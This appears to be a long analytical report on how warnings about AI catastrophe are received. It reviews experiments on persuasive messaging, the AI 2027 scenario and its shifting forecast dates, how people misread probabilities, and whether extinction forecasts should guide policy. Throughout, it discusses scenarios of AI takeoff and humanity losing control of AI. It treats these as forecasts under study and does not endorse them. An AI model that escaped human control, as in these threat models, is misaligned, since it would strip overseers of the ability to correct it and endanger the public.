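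Specific details also made some participants doubt the scenarios. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the consequences of the cuts, but others didn't believe it. In the satellite experiment, participants most often complained that the story was implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The dates and percentages in *AI 2027* probably help some readers picture the events and make others doubt them.

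Making a risk feel close doesn't make it more likely. The program could presumably make an invented danger feel close too, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn about this kind of misuse. They measured attitudes immediately after the task, so the effect may not have lasted.

Two other experiments with stories were about AI itself. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* suggests that vivid stories can increase concern, particularly when they put a human face on the risk. It adds that they can also cause too much concern, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) measured the range of harms people could imagine. Without a story, nearly four-fifths of the harms people named were about health, loss of a service or privacy. People who discussed a story interactively also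 named cultural and political harms and violence. This suggests officials might think of more dangers in a tabletop exercise than when reading a memo, but the stories were about medicine and the participants weren't officials.

### Which messages make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction can't build a mass movement. They want campaigners to talk about jobs, children and relationships instead, and then use the resulting public pressure to win laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI.

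They explain the failure with three ideas from psychology:

- **Avoidance of death.** People who are reminded that they will die become defensive and hold on more tightly to what they already believe.
- **Exponential growth.** People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them.
- **Personal relevance.** People engage more easily with information they can connect to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

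Researchers established these effects in other settings, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the effects explain responses to AI warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's results count somewhat against the first effect, in which people defend themselves against thoughts of death. People doing this should have dismissed headlines about existential risk from AI, but participants who read such headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm.

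On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

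This method only compares the messages with one another, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people and the highest-ranked one few. The survey also had no control group that saw no messages, and it didn't measure whether anyone acted. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected them to political action, so even the winning theme may not mobilize anyone. The scores also depended on the wording of individual messages. One message about an AI therapist significantly lowered the average for mental health, and three different messages about extinction might have scored better. The abstract says existential risk was the worst theme across all demographics, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

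*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a British trial run by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026. The group randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative, in which case 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

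Extinction came last in both the United States and Britain, and with two different methods, which is fairly good evidence that other subjects mobilize the public better. The results are less consistent about what to use instead, since jobs came first in the American survey but scored in the middle in Britain.

The essay also says a Seismic survey found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, cite Seismic's 2025 survey as showing that such concern was holding steady at around 60 percent. The two figures may come from different questions, but neither is reliable evidence of a trend.

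Even if campaigns about present harms work, the resulting laws may not help with takeoff. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger over chatbots and teenage suicides could lead to safety tests, outside audits and liability rules, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They acknowledge that lawmakers could stop at parental controls. Parents worried about chatbots seem especially unlikely to demand measures like the cut in computing power for AI research that Kokotajlo requested.

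### The effect of the Hugging Face attack

In late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks. They speculated that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll suggests that most people can take the possibility seriously. But telling a pollster about a concern takes little effort, and few voters ranked AI among their top issues in June. The polls are therefore stronger evidence against that speculation than against the claim that extinction is a poor message for mobilizing people.

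Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) may help explain why the warnings became easier to believe. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious ran tests with conservative and liberal men and women on July 28 and 29 and again on August 13 and 20. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and the change had "a sizable persuasive effect".

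The result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to start with something concrete. But it weakens their case against talking about catastrophe at all, because people found a future catastrophe plausible once they had heard about a real incident.

These tests are weak evidence, however. Engagious gives no sample size, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and it added an acknowledgment that the risk sounded like science fiction. Participants in the second round brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, perhaps because of that acknowledgment. A better test would have given both scripts to randomly chosen groups in the same week.

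Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently. People may not need to believe a takeoff forecast to support policies like these. A pause in AI development would be a stricter test of this, because it has greater downsides and is much harder to justify by present harms.

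### Legislators and their staff

None of these experiments recruited legislators or their staff. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI, and both that study and their own were surveys. The public's responses are therefore the main experimental clue to how a member of Congress might respond.

People who know less about AI risk seem to respond more to warnings. They changed their minds more at Harvard, and the As-If Machine had larger effects on them. A senator's AI adviser who has read dozens of forecasts would probably change their mind less than a town councillor hearing one for the first time. But legislators also have to consider voters, donors and their party, so even a large change in their private beliefs might have little effect on how they vote.

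The message that works best on the public may be the wrong one for lawmakers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction in public, but credits a three-person team at ControlAI with using that message to win over the British parliamentarians who backed its campaign. ControlAI didn't randomly assign some of them to hear about jobs or children instead, so nobody knows whether the extinction message persuaded them better than another would have.

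## How dates and probabilities are understood

When forecasters name the year an AI system will arrive, they are usually summarizing a list of probabilities. The middle column below is an invented example of such a list, written at the end of 2026. The right-hand column shows the same forecast a year later, if the system still hasn't arrived.

| Arrival | Forecast at the end of 2026 | Same forecast at the end of 2027 |
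|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | – |
| 2028 | 14% | 17% |
| 2029 | 11% | 13% |
| 2030 | 9% | 11% |
| 2031 | 7% | 8% |
| 2032 | 5% | 6% |
| Later or never | 38% | 45% |

In the middle column, 2027 has a higher probability than any other year, so it is the modal year. Adding the figures from the top gives 50 percent by the end of 2030, which is the median. There is an 84 percent chance that the system won't arrive in 2027, so the forecaster can say, without contradiction, that 2027 is the most likely year and that the system probably won't arrive then.

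To get the right-hand column, the forecaster removes 2027 and divides every other figure by 0.84, so that they add up to 100 again. The chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is now 49 percent, so the median falls in early 2032, more than a year later than before. The modal year has also moved, to 2028. Both changed only because 2027 passed without an arrival. Someone who reported only modal years could say "next year" several years in a row without changing their mind.

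A listener who remembers only the headline years hears 2027, sees nothing happen, and then hears 2032. This sounds like a failed prediction pushed back five years, even though the forecaster had put the odds against 2027 at more than five to one. The forecaster should lose very little credibility. If a rival had given 2027 only a 2 percent chance, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor the rival by just 54 to 46.

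Over a year, real forecasters learn much more than whether the system has arrived, so their dates can move further than this in either direction.

### The medians behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is named after Kokotajlo's modal year, the one he thought most likely. 2027 was also his median when he and his co-authors started writing in early 2024, but he moved his median to 2028 two months before they published. In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander and the rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one-in-five chance of events going at least that fast.

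AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists two forecasters' later medians for the arrival of AGI, which the project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
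| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Critics were right that the forecast had changed. In nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. These changes came before 2027 began, so they can't be explained by the date having passed. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. The group's new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models behind *AI 2027* had.

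But news coverage made the change look larger. The project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old modal year with the output of the new model, which is like comparing 2027 in the invented example with 2032. They had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website calculated from Lifland's assumptions. The project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. According to a comment under the *Clarifying* post, the project contacted the publications and only one replied, denying any error.

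The story changed further in coverage abroad. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed *The Guardian*'s report under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). It gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, presumably from the website's default setting. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that his group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the group published. Qubit's Hungarian article *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) stated that AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest". This treated the forecast's median as its lower limit, although a median leaves a 50 percent chance of an earlier arrival.

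### Moving the dates forward again

In 2026 the dates moved earlier instead. AI Futures Project reported that by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from around 2030 to 2027, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

These dates refer to different milestones and rest on different conditions, so they don't form a single series. Until August 2026, the forecasters hadn't agreed on whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Lifland and colleagues then settled on the second meaning. A chart of every date the group has published will therefore show some movement that doesn't come from changes in the forecasters' views about the technology.

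A revision toward an earlier date can also look like backing down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 headlined its report on the November update *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), or "Former OpenAI researcher changes his story." The article itself was careful, and pointed out that METR had only guessed how much of the acceleration came from AI.

The title of Lifland and colleagues' November post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", was less careful than the post itself, which called a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 no more than "likely". "After All" also suggests that 2027 had been a firm prediction from the start, the impression they had tried to correct in January. If "likely" means 65 percent, there is a 35 percent chance that many people will hear about a second failed prediction at the end of 2027.

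Forecasts from surveys of large groups also change a lot. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median year for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Such changes show that forecasters have changed their minds, but checking individual predictions is a better way to judge whether their method is any good.

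### How the scenario scored

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that, on quantitative measures, the world was moving at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. This figure is a speed, though readers could easily mistake it for the share of predictions that came true. At that speed, something the scenario placed 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027, would take about 32 months and happen at the end of 2027. The group calculated that the takeoff, which fills the year 2027 in the scenario, would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

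The results behind the average varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, up from 72 percent. The best score was 74.5 percent. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion the scenario implied. The length of coding task that AI could complete was on schedule when compared with the group's model, but a third behind when compared with the graph it had originally published, which contained an error.

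By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 percent and used 75 percent in their calculations. Part of the rise may be because they no longer counted the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. The largest error they found was expecting AI to become a more important issue to the public than their chosen survey showed, though they suspected that they had picked a poor measure.

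The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged the grades. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent rather than 65. But they published the predictions in advance and the calculations afterward, so a skeptic can redo the grading, which isn't possible with a company head's remark that AGI is a few years away.

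### How White House officials responded

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the people he called doomers had predicted that one company's model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He added that this could change.

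Sacks had a point about the competition. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario, put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind, but when the group later graded the scenario, it put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. Sacks also treated the absence of a rapid takeoff as a failed prediction, although the scenario had placed its takeoff in 2027. For August 2025, it described unreliable AI assistants that struggled to find users, which the group later graded as correct. Early signs could make a 2027 takeoff less likely, but they couldn't show in 2025 that the prediction had failed.

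Three months later, Kokotajlo's remark that he now expected AGI around 2030 reached the White House as well. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser there, was angry and felt he had been misled. Krishnan had some reason to feel that way, since the scenario had a year in its title, even if its footnotes qualified the date.

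Marcus drew a much stronger conclusion than the revision supports. The forecaster had become less confident in early dates, but Marcus wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". A median of around 2030 leaves a substantial chance that AGI arrives before the term ends in January 2029.

Officials who took the 2025 revisions to later dates as a reason to worry less should, to be consistent, have taken the 2026 revisions to earlier dates as a reason to worry more. They could also have ignored both because one small group's median isn't worth following that closely. Either approach is easier to defend than using only the revisions that suit existing policy.

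### Do dates change what the public wants?

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned about 2,400 American adults to read that AI able to transform the economy would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. Reading a forecast made people expect job losses somewhat sooner, but barely changed their support for policies such as retraining. The experiment is one of the few to vary the date in an AI forecast, but it concerned jobs rather than loss of control over AI, and participants didn't see a forecast date pass.

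The evidence on how people respond to failed warnings comes from weather forecasting. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. When the advice they received produced more false alarms, they followed it less and made worse decisions. When it included the probability of freezing, they followed it more and made better decisions. This suggests that if superintelligence didn't arrive in 2027, a forecaster who had said "16 percent in 2027" would keep more trust than one who had said "2027". But the participants got many forecasts and soon saw how each turned out. Superintelligence will arrive at most once, so people can't learn from a long record how reliable its forecasters are.

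### What "likely" means

Many forecasts express probability with a word such as "likely" instead of a number. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the CIA's national estimates, discovered in 1951 that people can interpret such wording very differently. His office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said about 65 percent. The official was startled because he had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

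In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed attaching a number to each word that expresses probability, so that "probable" would mean about 75 percent, give or take 12. Many institutions now have such scales, but they differ. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent in American intelligence reports and at least 66 percent in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. A reader used to either scale could apply the wrong number to the "likely" in the November forecast.

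Publishing a scale doesn't solve the problem, as David Budescu and colleagues showed with the climate panel's terms. In 2009 they had 223 people read sentences from one of its reports and state the probabilities they thought the authors meant. Some participants could consult the panel's scale, while others saw the numbers printed next to the word in each sentence. People's answers were generally too close to 50 percent, even when they had the scale, but putting numbers in the text helped. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

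If this carries over to AI, listeners would overestimate the probability an expert has in mind when calling extinction "very unlikely" and underestimate it when an expert calls automated research "very likely". If experts at a hearing rely on such phrases, dangers with very different probabilities could sound about equally likely.

The wording of a probability also affects what people conclude from it. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999) asked people whether a patient should try a treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when this was "quite uncertain", although people take the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. In November, Mowshowitz used both kinds of wording in one sentence, calling it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity would lose control during 2027. On the British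 intelligence scale, a "realistic possibility" is 40 to 50 percent and "unlikely" is 25 to 35 percent. He wasn't using that scale, but an adviser could make him sound alarmed or relaxed by quoting only one of the two phrases.

A date or probability doesn't help if people disagree about what event it refers to. After METR's report, Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz shows that readers immediately asked what that meant. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observed that some people use the phrase as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. A legislator would need to prepare quite differently for each.

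### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Witnesses may fear that admitting how little they know will make lawmakers stop listening. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants saw a figure on a subject such as unemployment, immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

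People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or in words. The range reduced their trust in the figure and its source very little, if at all. The verbal hedge reduced trust more, but the effect was still small. A range shows how far off the figure might be, which people have to guess from "somewhat higher or lower". On this evidence, a forecaster should say "between 2027 and 2035" rather than "around 2030, but there's a lot of uncertainty".

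These figures described the present or recent past, where people may assume that a true value exists and that someone competent has measured it. An eight-year range for the arrival of superintelligence might sound more like an admission of ignorance. Van der Bles and colleagues didn't test this, or how people respond when experts give different ranges.

Listeners also need to know what a range covers. METR's headline finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled came with several ranges. 凤凰网 reported a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end of that range, progress would be only 10 percent faster than before. A senator who heard only the first range would reasonably conclude that a large acceleration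 was certain, when that conclusion partly depended on METR's assumptions about the questions.

### Officials and numbers

Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) asked national security professionals to read fictional scenarios and decide whether to approve a risky action. Those who saw probabilities as numbers were less willing to act, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who saw them as words. Intelligence officials have long worried that exact probabilities have the opposite effect and make decision-makers overconfident.

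None of the scenarios was about superintelligence. If the result still applies, Kokotajlo's "about 50%" may have made the senators more receptive to his request for transparency, which would give them more information, than to a cut in computing power for research. It is less clear which choice officials would see as the risky one, since both slowing AI down and letting it continue could turn out very badly.

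Friedman and his co-authors also found that using numbers made officials more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, especially the least accurate officials. In a later study of about 2,000 officials from NATO countries and their partners, Friedman (2025) found that nearly all were overconfident. Statements they thought 90 percent likely to be true were true a little under 60 percent of the time. Two minutes of training noticeably improved their estimates. An overconfident official may hear "50 percent by 2028", decide it feels wrong, and put far too much faith in their own estimate of 5 percent.

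Replacing numbers with words loses information. Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics to the probabilities that common verbal terms stand for. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Most of the questions covered events within about a year, and the forecasters got regular feedback, so the study can't show that the difference between 45 and 50 percent means anything in a forecast of superintelligence.

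### Why a detailed story feels likely

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario contains five developments, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten such developments it falls to about 11 percent, even though a reader would find each step believable. *AI 2027* contains dozens of developments. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors accepted this tradeoff because a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something to examine.

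Readers tend to find a scenario more probable when it includes more detail, although each added detail can only make it less probable or leave its probability unchanged. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Some critics argue that participants took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. The error also becomes less common when the question asks how many of 100 such women fit each description.

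Their experiment at a forecasting congress in 1982 is closer to the case of AI, because the 115 participants were professionals. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it. No participant saw both versions, so nobody could notice that the two events together had been rated more likely than one of them alone.

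A scenario about AI supplies reasons in the same way. In *AI 2027*, the American company feels it can't stop because China has stolen a model, and it ignores a warning because it feels it can't stop. Each step makes the next seem natural, even though each added step lowers the probability of the whole scenario.

The closest test of this with AI forecasts comes from the surveys of AI researchers. Their median probability was higher for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI than for one caused by AI in any way. The gap appeared in both 2022 and 2023, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, many people answer these questions in round numbers, and a fairly small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

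The low probability of a detailed story can also mislead people in the other direction. Marcus argued in 2025 that the future was very unlikely to go exactly as *AI 2027* described. He was right, but the same is true of any equally detailed story in which AI disappoints everyone. The chance that people lose control of AI is the combined chance of all the ways it could happen, including ways that nobody has written down. A lawmaker who rejects the danger because China may never steal a model makes nearly the same mistake as one who expects the theft because the story was convincing.

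## Whether uncertain forecasts should guide policy

A lawmaker can understand exactly what a forecaster means by a 10 percent chance of extinction and still have no good reason to believe it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University argue that governments should disregard such numbers, though they don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using it. They say a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and a number that its author can't explain doesn't do that. For example, restricting the open release of AI models would burden many people now because of a danger they may reasonably doubt.

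### Where a probability could come from

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic by counting similar past cases, by reasoning from a trusted theory, or by having good judgment. They think all three fail for forecasts of human extinction from AI.

Car insurers estimate risk by looking up how often similar drivers have crashed. The answer depends on which drivers they treat as similar, but it may vary by only 20 percent or so. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015, a forecaster could have treated Greece leaving the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For forecasts about AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose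 control of it.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate when computers will match the human brain, but Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Even a precise figure wouldn't show whether people would stay in control of AI.

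The remaining basis for a forecast is judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a high estimate from the experts and a low one from the superforecasters differ by a factor of at least 100. They are comparing opposite ends of two groups whose medians differ by a factor of about eight. But the AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves, as the top of their middle range was 48 times the bottom.

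Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good scores on other questions are a poor guide to whose forecasts of rare dangers to trust, because scores barely reflect a habit of exaggerating those dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, identifying the worse forecaster would take about 100 million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

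These figures depend heavily on the setup, because only one question in 100 is about an event rare enough for the habit of overestimating very small probabilities to matter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1 percent were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore reveal the habit. They wouldn't show whether the forecaster also exaggerates the danger from AI, which may have little in common with the other events.

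Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They admit there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave these out because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

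A reader who commented on the essay replied that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. A government can do nothing without naming a probability, but that choice makes sense only if the probability is fairly low or the available measures don't work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom partly answers this, because a liberal state needs a better reason to ban something than to leave it alone. The argument is much weaker against publicly funded safety tests, which restrict hardly anyone.

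### An expected-cost example

Cheap precautions can be worthwhile even when the danger is improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent probability and would cause $10 trillion in damage. A testing program costs $0.5 billion and reduces the probability by a tenth, to 0.9 percent. Its expected benefit is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which exceeds its cost. A mandatory slowdown costs $100 billion and halves the probability, to 0.5 percent. Its expected benefit is 0.005 × $10 trillion, or $50 billion, so it isn't worth the cost.

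Now suppose that the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, a factor of 100.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit of testing (cost: $0.5 billion) | Expected benefit of slowdown (cost: $100 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $500 billion |

Testing is worth its cost in every row, so a government can adopt it without settling which probability is right. The slowdown is worth its cost only in the last row. But if all three rows are equally likely, the average probability is 3.7 percent and the slowdown's expected benefit is $185 billion, which is more than it costs. That result depends almost entirely on the high estimate in the last row. Without that row, the average probability falls to 0.55 percent and the expected benefit to about $28 billion.

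Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. One alternative is the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. Here it is 1 percent, which is too low to make the slowdown worthwhile. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one participant defended a version of the geometric mean as the default but thought there was a reasonable case for simple averages too. If a government believes that the three rows are equally likely, the simple average is the right one for calculating expected cost. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining the opinions of several forecasters when the highest may be a mistake, but with AI nobody can tell whether the 10 percent is a mistake.

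The calculation also fails if the damage is extinction. Some people value all possible future lives so highly that even a tiny probability of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else.

The effect of the slowdown may be the least certain number in the example. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development increases the risk, the slowdown would do harm in every row, and the most harm where the danger was greatest. A senator deciding whether to vote for it would learn more from asking how it would change the probability than from asking for a better estimate of the probability.

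### How well forecasters have done

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for unprecedented events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. One of Hickman's arguments is that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can track who consistently predicts AI progress correctly.

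The 2022 tournament allows some of this tracking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved.

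| Test | Subject | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Events with a 25 percent probability happen fairly often, so the experts weren't badly wrong on any single test. The three results also aren't independent, because the same language models improved on all three tests. But the superforecasters did worse than the experts each time. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who gives weight to these groups' estimates of AI risk should prefer the superforecasters.

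Predictions about larger changes have often been too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals that followed this advice would now be short of radiologists. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. It found experts' forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

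Forecasters can underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate its progress on everything else, because a test usually turns out to measure less than people expected. Metaculus users gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought passing such exams wouldn't even show whether AI could replace workers.

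A forecaster who correctly predicted every AI benchmark result would deserve more trust about when AI will automate research, but not much more about what happens afterward, including whether AI causes human extinction. To estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster has to multiply the chance that someone builds superintelligence by the chance that people then lose control of it and the chance that this kills everyone. Benchmark results mainly affect the first number. If they raised it from 50 to 90 percent, the final estimate would not quite double, while the other two numbers could still be wrong by a factor of 100.

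### Scenarios and conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to organize scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. In the same way, agencies could plan both for AI that automates most research by 2028 and for AI that stalls. They would then look for measures that help in most scenarios, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems.

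Scenario planning reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it. Planners can think of far more scenarios than they can prepare for, so they leave out those that seem too unlikely, such as an alien invasion. Choosing among scenarios therefore requires a rough judgment of probability, which may be harder to challenge than a published number.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions. If a forecaster says there is a 20 percent chance of losing control of an AI system by 2035, a legislator still doesn't know what to do about it. It would be more useful to ask how likely this is if Congress requires outside testing and how likely it is if Congress doesn't. If the answers are 15 and 20 percent, the forecaster apparently expects testing to reduce the risk by a quarter.

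Forecasts of the risk with and without required testing can be misleading. Congress might require testing only after a frightening accident, and a world with such an accident is probably more dangerous than one without it. A forecaster who considers this could give a higher probability of harm with testing than without it, even while believing that testing helps. The question should therefore specify that Congress acts now, for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Scoring the forecasts is also difficult because only one of the two scenarios will happen.

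### A trigger for reassessment

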